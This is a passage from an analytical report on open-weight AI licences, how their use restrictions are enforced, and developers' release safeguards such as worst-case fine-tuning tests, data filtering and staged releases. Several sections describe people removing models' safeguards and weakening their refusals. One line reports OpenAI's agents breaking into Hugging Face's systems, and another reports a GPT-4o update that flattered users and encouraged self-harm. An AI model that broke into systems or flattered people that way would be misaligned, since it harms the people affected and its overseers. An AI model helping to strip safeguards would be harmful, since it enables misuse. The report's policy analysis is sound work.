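The change is less widespread than these examples suggest. The Linux Foundation developed the OpenMDW licence with Amazon, Meta and others, according to its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), but Meta later chose its own licence for Muse Spark Open, with a revenue threshold for companies that sell access to the model. MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model, and its looser terms for M3 still allow commercial use only up to a revenue threshold of $20 million. Permissive licences seem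 to be prevailing for small models and among companies that do not need to earn money from the model itself.

### The argument over fields of use

People in the open-source movement object to ethical bans on principle. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, sums up the open-source standard as the freedom to use, study, modify and share, for anyone and for any purpose. The sixth of the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's definition, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that bans medical advice or weapons fails this criterion. One participant in the OpenMDW review, in *For Approval*, wrote that the Initiative has no looser standard for AI. The open-source label also has some legal value, because EU law exempts certain open-source models from documentation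 duties.

The practical argument against use restrictions is that they make components harder to combine. A software product may contain hundreds of open-source components, and a company can use them together because none of their licences limits what the product is for. If every component had its own list of banned uses, the company would have to comply with all the lists and check them again whenever the product changed. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* criticises custom model licences for this kind of friction and uncertainty.

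Use restrictions also affect people their drafters didn't have in mind. On BigScience's feedback page, a researcher in linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking writing, objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text. Labelling the text would defeat the purpose of hiding a message in it. BigScience had presumably been thinking of fake news and automated accounts. More exceptions could have solved the problem, but they would also have made the licence harder to apply.

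Supporters of restrictions argue that a language model can do far more than ordinary software, so its developer can foresee serious misuse without knowing who will commit it. BigScience wrote that it did not want to impose its values on users but was determined to take "tangible steps" against inappropriate uses. The OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, which describes a version of BLOOM's licence for other models, presents the bans as limited to critical scenarios, with free access and redistribution for everything else.

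Chae and colleagues also want developers to put use policies inside licences. They argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for a separate policy, because it grants broad rights and sets out a complete list of conditions for redistribution. A developer that adds a policy on its website is therefore asking users to give up rights that the licence gives them. Chae and colleagues propose a modified Apache licence with the policy attached as an exhibit. They expect such policies to influence what the community regards as acceptable even when nobody goes to court.

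An ethics clause in a licence can make the most difference to organisations that obey the law and want to do something the law permits. BLOOM's licence, for example, bans profiling by the police and automated decisions about people's legal rights. Police forces and insurers have lawyers, and many would avoid a model whose licence forbade their plans. A licence is not a reliable way to stop fraud or the design of a biological weapon, which are already illegal, because criminals will ignore it.

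For the same reason, these bans need the most justification. They let a group of researchers set rules for public bodies that an elected parliament chose not to set. Chae and colleagues cite Kevin Klyman, who argues that such restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society largely agrees that the conduct they forbid is wrong. But when people agree strongly enough, the conduct is usually already illegal. That leaves a fairly small set of useful bans, mainly for countries whose laws do not yet cover the conduct. BLOOM's ban on police profiling may belong in this set. Its blanket ban on medical advice looks much too broad, since it would stop a clinic from using even a carefully tested version of the model.

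### Does the funder predict the licence?

The type of funder only loosely predicts the licence. The link is clearest for Nvidia, which sells chips and so has little to gain from restricting use. It chose a licence that forbids no uses. Poolside, in which Nvidia has invested, uses the same licence. Moonshot also fits the pattern. Graham and Xu link its charge for resale to the cost of training and its plans to go public.

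Other start-ups that depend on investors made different choices. Arcee moved to OpenMDW, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence and raised its API prices instead. DeepSeek, which was built with a hedge fund's profits, also uses the MIT licence. Licences for state-supported models vary too. BLOOM's licence bans 13 uses. Falcon 3 and K2 Horizon both come from Abu Dhabi, but Falcon 3 has a use policy and K2 Horizon has a plain Apache 2.0 licence.

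Alibaba and Meta are the best evidence that licence terms depend on more than who funds a model. Each company pays for all its models from one corporate budget, yet each has released one under Apache 2.0 and a larger one under terms that charge big resellers. The models differ in how much the company could earn by selling access to them. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives the same reason for some Chinese laboratories' decision in April 2026 to keep their newest models closed: they needed money, and small open models would not bring in enough.

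This explains commercial terms better than ethical bans. An academic project, an advertising company and a state institute have all banned harmful uses, and none is known to have done so because a funder asked. The release date is a better guide to whether a licence has such bans. Most of the bans in this comparison first appeared between 2022 and 2024, when developers were still working out what an AI licence should contain, and no licence for the 2026 models in the table is known to list harmful uses. This is only a rough pattern, since the comparison covers about a dozen releases.

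## Whether licence restrictions can be enforced

No court is known to have enforced an ethics clause in a model licence. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024), Henderson and Lemley wrote that, to their knowledge, no developer had asked a court to do so, despite clear breaches. Someone may have sued since then, but in 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on whether copyright, the right most licences depend on, protects model weights. To enforce such a clause, a developer would have to learn of a breach, identify the user, prove that the model was its own, establish a legal right, and obtain a worthwhile remedy.

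### Finding a breach and tracing it

A company that runs its own model can see misuse and close the account. In January 2024, OpenAI did this to a developer whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The developer of an open-weight model gets no record of how others use it, so it usually learns of a breach only when the user publishes something or an outsider notices. The makers of badLlama, a version of Llama without its safeguards, described their work in public, which a fraudster would not have done. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think badLlama plausibly violates Meta's licence.

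The user is easy to identify when a company sells a product under its own name, but may be impossible to identify when someone has passed a copy on privately, because no platform has a record of the download.

The developer must also prove where the model came from, and retraining makes this harder. Cursor updated all of the model's parameters during reinforcement learning and did not release the resulting weights, so Moonshot could not compare them with Kimi's. Moonshot's staff instead examined the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that they found it identical to Kimi's. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a developer can use a published tokeniser in a model it trains from scratch. Moonshot could have demanded Cursor's training records in a lawsuit, but it would have needed enough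 evidence to start one.

### Copyright in the weights

A licence normally gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover a model's weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer has little to withhold from users it wants to exclude, such as a police force or an arms manufacturer. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover weights in the United States.

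American copyright protects only what human authors create. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and it will not register pictures whose details the machine determined. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Researchers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets each of the model's billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Weights are the numbers in a calculation that turns an input into an output, so a court could well regard them as purely functional.

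An argument for copyright in model weights comes from the law on ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an American appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads Llama copies the whole file in much the same way. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code comes from a program that a person wrote, and weights do not.

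A developer could claim instead that the weights are a protected compilation of its training data. But most developers collect that data automatically from the web, which takes little creative selection, and a finished model rarely resembles the data closely enough to count as an adaptation of it. A developer could also write a text, train the model to memorise it, and argue that every copy of the model contains a copy of the text. Few developers would want to argue this in court, because authors and publishers are making the same argument against AI companies.

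The European Union may offer more protection, because it gives those who invest in a database a separate right that does not depend on human creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify as a database of individually retrievable numbers. But the EU's Court of Justice counts only investment in collecting existing data, and training arguably creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it might help Mistral but probably not Moonshot.

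Even a developer with a valid copyright could not use it against every forbidden use. In the United States, a copyright owner can sue for infringement over a broken licence term only if the term is a condition of the permission and is connected to a right that copyright reserves, such as copying. Any other term is an ordinary promise. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court held that players who used bots in World of Warcraft had broken a promise to the game's maker but had not infringed its copyright. A ban on using a model to give medical advice looks like the same kind of promise. BigCode's licence calls compliance with its bans a condition, but that wording may not support an infringement claim if the forbidden act is unrelated to copying.

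Flow-down clauses have a stronger legal basis, because passing on a copy of the licence is closely tied to distributing the model. Another appeals court enforced roughly similar conditions for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A developer might therefore have a stronger case against someone who distributed the model without the licence than against someone who used the model to do harm.

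### Notice and assent

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract and show notice and assent, meaning that the user had a fair chance to see the terms and did something to accept them. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the court held that a customer was not bound by terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages when he had never clicked on the link.

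Meta deals with this problem by making people accept Llama's licence before they download the model from its official pages. But someone who gets the file from another user hasn't accepted the licence. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect this to defeat some claims even against people who clicked "accept".

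A use policy that is separate from an Apache or MIT licence is even weaker, because the licence already allows what the policy forbids. Suppose an insurer uses Qwen3.8-27B for a purpose that Alibaba's usage policy forbids. Alibaba could argue that the policy is a separate agreement, but it would have to prove that the insurer accepted it. The insurer could reply that it had read the licence that came with the files and had never heard of the policy.

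### How restrictions disappear

People often ignore flow-down clauses when they pass on a modified model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that when people change the licence on a model derived from Google's Gemma, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's own licence at the time contained use bans and required anyone who passed on a modified version to include a copy of the terms. Licence changes on the platform followed a pattern. The researchers could rank the licences so that 84 percent of changes went in the same direction, broadly from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft licences. (A copyleft licence requires modified versions to stay under the same terms.)

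Someone who downloads a Gemma model that has been relabelled with a permissive licence has no notice of Google's use restrictions, so Google would probably lose a contract claim against them. A copyright claim might survive, because the person who relabelled the model could not give away rights that Google had kept. But that claim would require a copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt Google has.

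Restrictions also disappear when programmers build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 9,112 popular models from records on 1.6 million and searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for software projects that load them. They found about 136,000 projects and 362,424 links between a model's licence and a project's licence. The two licences conflicted in 35.5 percent of the links, mostly because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models with AI-specific licences, the group that includes those with use bans, led to a project with a licence of the same kind, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licences.

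The rate of 35.5 percent depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. It was 1.1 percent under the rules from an earlier study and 3.2 percent under those of an EU licensing tool. Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own rules because the older ones were not designed for AI licences. But a project's licence covers only its own code. A program under the MIT licence that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs does not contain Llama, and its user still receives the weights under Meta's terms. Many of these conflicts may therefore not be breaches, but they still matter because a user who reads only the program's licence will not learn that the model has restrictions. Carelessness probably explains much of the problem, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts.

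Developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In the chains where all three were labelled with permissive licences, 95.8 percent of the 4,077 models lacked the full licence text. Of the applications built on models with complete licence documents, only 5.75 percent preserved the model's copyright notice.

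Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use a model without its licence text may have no valid permission. This seems overstated, since a developer that had labelled its model "MIT" would struggle to persuade a court that it had never given permission. The finding is a bigger problem for developers who rely on use bans. If software makers rarely pass on a short copyright notice, they are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

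### What a developer could win

A court could award the developer money or order the user to stop. Damages usually compensate for a loss, and a developer that gives its model away may lose very little when someone misuses it. The harm falls on others, such as women whose faces appear in fake pornography, and they generally cannot sue under a licence they are not party to. Almost all licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion forbid this kind of pornography, yet Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued any of the many people who made it. They doubt that cost is the main reason developers haven't sued, because some are among the world's largest companies. They think the legal claim is too uncertain.

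The action that was taken came from a public official, the San Francisco City Attorney, who in August 2024 sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make fake pornography. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on whether anyone owned the weights or whether the operators had agreed to a licence.

A developer can also ask hosting platforms to remove copies. In March 2023, when unofficial copies of the first Llama were spreading, Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects hosts from liability if they remove material after a copyright complaint. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. Under that law, a host can restore contested material unless the complainant sues. Meta would have had to sue to keep contested copies down, and a court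 might have ruled that it had no copyright in Llama's weights.

### Llama and the Chinese military

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report from November 2024 (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), revealed that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 military dialogues and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters could not establish whether the army had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could achieve much.

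The early obstacles hardly applied here, because the researchers had named Llama in an academic paper. It is less clear which licence terms they broke. Reuters calls the model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also links it to Llama 2 but describes training on one trillion tokens, which fits the first version. Meta offered the first Llama under a different licence, for research and non-commercial use, and copies soon leaked. If the researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

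Meta had clearer grounds for complaint against staff at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to plan how to jam enemy radar in simulated air combat. Llama 2's policy bans military use. Cheung reports that the system's scores improved by about 25 to 31 percent.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could have tried to end the researchers' licence or sued them, but there is no report that it did either. A foreign army can often claim immunity from lawsuits in the United States, and in China Meta would have been suing the army's own institutes. Even if Meta had won a lawsuit, that would not have removed the model from the institutes' computers.

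Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the case as a reason to worry more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids. It is hard to disagree where users like these are concerned, but a developer would have a better chance of enforcing a licence against almost any defendant other than a foreign military.

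Days later Meta relaxed the same ban to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Clegg (2024) announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 companies that would help, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Scale AI, one of the 14, was adapting the model to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. NDTV described the decision as an exception to Meta's policy. Meta was entitled to make exceptions as Llama's owner, but the clause now in effect banned only military use that Meta had not approved.

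### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's dispute with Cursor, which had launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi, was about credit rather than harm. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the K2.5 licence has the same naming requirement as K2's, with the same thresholds. Those thresholds are based on users and revenue, so Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation does not prove that the requirement applied, although BestHub treats it as proof. But a company worth that much very probably earned the $20 million a month that triggers the requirement.

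The developer who spotted Kimi's identifier did so by inspecting traffic that Cursor had apparently forgotten to protect. VentureBeat reports that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly blocked it again. Moonshot's staff then publicly questioned whether Cursor had paid and had complied with the licence.

The dispute ended on 20 March 2026, when Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used the model through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor promised to disclose its base model next time. Nobody ruled on whether Cursor had broken the licence. The terms of the partnership are not public, and they may have replaced the licence's requirement to display the name.

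Moonshot got public credit within days and without a lawsuit. It had advantages that Meta lacked against the Chinese army, because Cursor cared about its reputation and obtained the model through a company that Moonshot already dealt with. Cursor could also fix the problem by adding a name. A company that had built a police profiling tool on BLOOM would have to give up the product, and would probably fight harder.

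### What restrictions can do without a court

Supporters of use restrictions can accept most of these difficulties and still favour restrictions, because many organisations follow rules that nobody enforces. Meta's formal announcement of an exception for defence contractors is some evidence of this, since it would have had little purpose if contractors ignored the ban anyway. But nobody seems to have counted the companies that rejected a model because of its licence. The GitHub figures are of little help here because they cover publicly shared code, not the internal systems of banks or insurers.

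Licence restrictions may also guide hosting platforms, which can remove a model under their own rules without deciding whether anyone owns the weights. Meta's takedown campaign is only modest evidence for this, because it gave hosts a reason to act but did not stop Llama from spreading.

The best evidence on norms is that software projects kept copyleft licences far more often than AI-specific ones. Programmers have known copyleft for decades, and courts have enforced open-source conditions. People might come to respect AI licences in the same way as they get used to them. But programmers who choose copyleft models may already favour such licences for their own work, which could explain part of the difference.

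Developers do not always act on the restrictions they publish. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the developers' terms restricted it. They also worry that lawmakers take such terms too seriously. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to Llama 2's use policy. California's AI Transparency Act, passed the same year, requires developers to oblige licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because a statute binds people who never accepted a licence.

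## What developers can control before and after release

A licence works only if users comply or a court enforces it. A closed developer has more direct means of control, and a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up most of them.

### Five powers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released that August and that is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it had the same faults, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not remove the old one from computers that already had it.

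Correcting a fault is one of five powers that depend on who runs the model.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The developer can monitor requests and answers | The developer learns only what users publish or hosts report |
| Blocking a user | The developer can close the account | The developer cannot stop someone who has the file |
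| Correcting a fault | One change reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can take down its own page, but copies remain |
| Tracing modified versions | Customers modify the model on the developer's servers, if at all | The developer can sometimes recognise a version that it is able to examine |

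Developers of closed models have limited control too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers allowed to fine-tune a closed model can override its safeguards, and that the developer sees little of what people do with the model's answers. But the developer can close an account or change the model once it learns of a problem.

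Companies that rent out access to the largest open models have some of the control that the developer has lost. Running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that such a group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, although ordinary users would still need somewhere to run it.

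### What an open developer can still do

A developer that finds a fault in a released model can put a warning on the model's page. It usually has no list of the people who downloaded the file, so only those who return to the page will see the warning. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, recommends that developers also watch forums and social media for signs of misuse and give outsiders a way to report problems.

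The developer can also release a better version. But a hospital that has fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat the fine-tuning and its own tests before switching, and it might put this off for months. Someone exploiting the fault will not switch. Slow updates matter more when many products use the same few models, because one fault can then cause failures in all those products.

Fingerprints help developers trace their models. A developer can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, or hide a pattern in its weights, and later check a suspect model for either. A fingerprint would have given Moonshot better evidence against Cursor than a matching tokeniser. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat these methods with some effort. A fingerprint also identifies only the model, not the person running it, so it is more useful for proving a breach of licence than for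 stopping a fraud.

Under its licence for GLM-5.3, Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai) requires very large companies to pass a security review before any commercial use and decides what the review covers, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Companies that only build the model into a finished product are exempt. Large cloud providers are unlikely to misuse a model in secret, but they could give many other people access to it, so reviewing how they screen customers could be worthwhile.

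### What hosting platforms can remove

A hosting platform can take down a model's page, hide the model from search results, require users to log in before downloading, or suspend the uploader. Partnership on AI notes that these measures work better against uploaders than against downloaders. If the platform also runs the model for its users, it can monitor them much as the developer of a closed model can.

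Hugging Face disabled the model GPT-4chan in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which was notorious for racist abuse, and then let the model post there automatically. Researchers protested, and Hugging Face first restricted downloads and then stopped them. By then people had reportedly downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. EleutherAI had no use restriction to invoke because it had released GPT-J under Apache 2.0, but Hugging Face could still disable the model because it decides what to host.

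Such removals are rare. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Hugging Face has some reason to tolerate them, because a model that refuses less can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, American models refused to help with the investigation, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

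Platforms could review models before publishing them. Partnership on AI thinks this would be awkward for developers who update their work often, and that it might turn a neutral host into a publisher. A platform would also struggle to tell from the files what a model can do.

### Apertus and its filter for personal data

The universities behind Apertus took on a task that continues after release, which is rare. A language model can memorise personal details from its training text, and people may ask the developer to delete them. In the September 2025 release terms, the universities promised to provide a regularly updated file reflecting these requests and strongly advised users to download it every six months.

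The file contains hash values, short codes computed from pieces of text, so the developers do not have to publish the personal details. A program computes the same kind of code for what the model writes and removes anything that matches. The details remain in the weights, however, and users who ignore the advice and leave the filter off will still see them. When Apertus came out, no filter was available yet, according to its page.

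Even so, the arrangement gives people someone to complain to and conscientious businesses a way to act on the complaint. It would not stop a user who is looking for the personal details. This kind of filter also could not block dangerous abilities, because a model can explain the same thing in many different ways.

### Why the release decision matters so much

After release, warnings, updates and filters work only if users choose to follow or install them. Any protection against other users has to be built into the weights, and further training can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The people who decide on a release therefore have the last reliable chance to prevent misuse, so a parent company or investor that wants more caution has to insist on it before the weights are public.

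A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it openly, but keeping it closed leaves the option of opening it later. This is a good reason to wait and gather evidence when the risks are uncertain. The company can estimate roughly what it would lose from a month's delay, while the harm from an open release is much harder to estimate.

### Testing a deliberately worsened model

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the most important of these. The researchers assumed that somebody would remove the model's safeguards, so they trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model web access. For hacking, they used security contests in which the model has to break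 into practice systems.

This version performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so it doesn't discredit the test. The test's main weakness is that it measured only what OpenAI's own staff could get out of the model with 2025 methods. Someone with better methods or more computing power might get further. The test still gives a better idea of the worst case than ordinary testing, which shows only what a model does before anyone has modified it.

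Petropoulos and colleagues object more strongly to OpenAI's standard, which they call a "moving target" because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever else existed at the time. Nobody outside the company had to approve the conclusion. The comparison makes sense for a single release, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already download does little extra harm, but each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if every release looks acceptable on its own.

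### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. One version of the filter used a list of technical terms to flag documents and a small language model to select which of those to drop. The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge.

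The filtered models held out against as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' performance on unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, it took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. (Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so this is not an outside assessment.)

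Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Their models were also much smaller than frontier models, so the results may not carry over. Wallace and colleagues tried a filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science, depending on how developers do it. They think it works less well for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and they leave open whether it can separate hacking from computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

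Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, after finding that hacking-related text and exercises had entered the later stages of training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed this material from the text used in mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final refinement, and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. It kept general programming exercises.

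Moonshot compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent and the filtered model 81.0 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The filtering reduced the improvement over that predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

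The modest effect fits Casper and colleagues' point that a model good at programming already has much of the skill needed to attack software. Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill. The reported comparison tested the model as released, so it does not show how quickly further training would restore the missing skill.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like OpenAI's standard, this threshold keeps rising because closed models keep getting better at hacking. Moonshot may also have been influenced by the Chinese government's proposal, a week earlier, to ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious software. It made its strongest model somewhat less capable before release and published how much capability the model lost, which few developers have done.

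### Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages

Two months earlier, Zhipu had made the opposite choice and trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. The model also became much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on real software, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed "faster than we expected". The size of the jump may well have surprised Zhipu, but the company had chosen to train the model in this field.

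On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security companies could use the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

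A delay of this kind gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release and gives defenders a head start. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, over 1,000 of them serious. The delay gave maintainers two more weeks to fix them, which is probably too short for the largest projects.

Zhipu's protections for GLM-5.3 included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training comes with the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic later tested the model and found that it could weaken the refusals while leaving most of the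 model's normal abilities intact. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, but Zhipu had itself acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

While Zhipu was still holding back the main model, it published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known security flaws, including a recent one in Google's Chrome browser. Flash combined the flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Testing the main model carefully is of limited use if a cheaper model with some of the same skills is already public.

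A gap between launch and open release also lets outsiders test a model in time to affect the decision to release its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI assessed its hacking skills in between. K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average, and a weaker result like K3's supports releasing the weights.

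Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. This was too late to change the release, though users could still be warned.

### The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which turns these practices into a procedure for deciding on a release. It has three zones:

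- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and a way to receive reports.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can give access to vetted researchers, offer the model through its own service while it studies the weights, or release it in stages.
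- In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line in a field such as hacking or biological threats. The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has assessed the model again.

If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot take the weights back, so the framework can only recommend measures that others, such as hosting platforms, could take.

Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A developer that offers its model only through a monitored service can block some attempts to use it for cyberattacks by refusing requests, monitoring use and closing accounts, so it can tolerate a more capable model than an open developer can. An open developer has to assume that a well-equipped team will remove the safeguards and train the model further, and must judge the release by what that team could achieve. It also can't choose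 who gets the model, because the file is released to everyone at once.

For the lower threshold, the framework relies on the developer's judgement rather than a number. The developer weighs the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they might run it against society's capacity to cope. A model that is unacceptable today could therefore become acceptable once defences improve. This is sensible in principle, but a developer that wants to release can always take an optimistic view of society's defences. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, and the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule them.

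Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Zhipu. The company knows the practical problems of an open release, and a framework that a leading developer helped write may be more likely to be used. But Zhipu has an interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example to follow and write that the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Zhipu's own announcement of 14 August, which could only describe a plan because the weights weren't due for another two weeks. They also thank Wagner, who had praised the delay in the press, for his comments on the framework.

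The framework does not say who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm, a question Tse and colleagues call "not yet settled". They want modifiers, hosts and businesses to set up their own safety procedures, because the original developer's do not carry over to them. This could help with companies that intend to behave well, but it leaves nobody responsible for an anonymous copy.

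### Who publishes test results

A developer's source of funding poorly predicts how much testing it publishes, and large companies differ widely. OpenAI, which funds its open models from its closed-model business, published the method and results of its worst-case test. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Alibaba released a model of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation, and they say the same of DeepSeek. Chae and colleagues found a similar split among large companies in their word counts.

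Among the investor-funded start-ups, Moonshot published a before-and-after comparison for one danger. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores on more than a dozen tests of ability, including three on hacking, but it includes no refusal rates and no results from the safety evaluation that justified the delay. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month.

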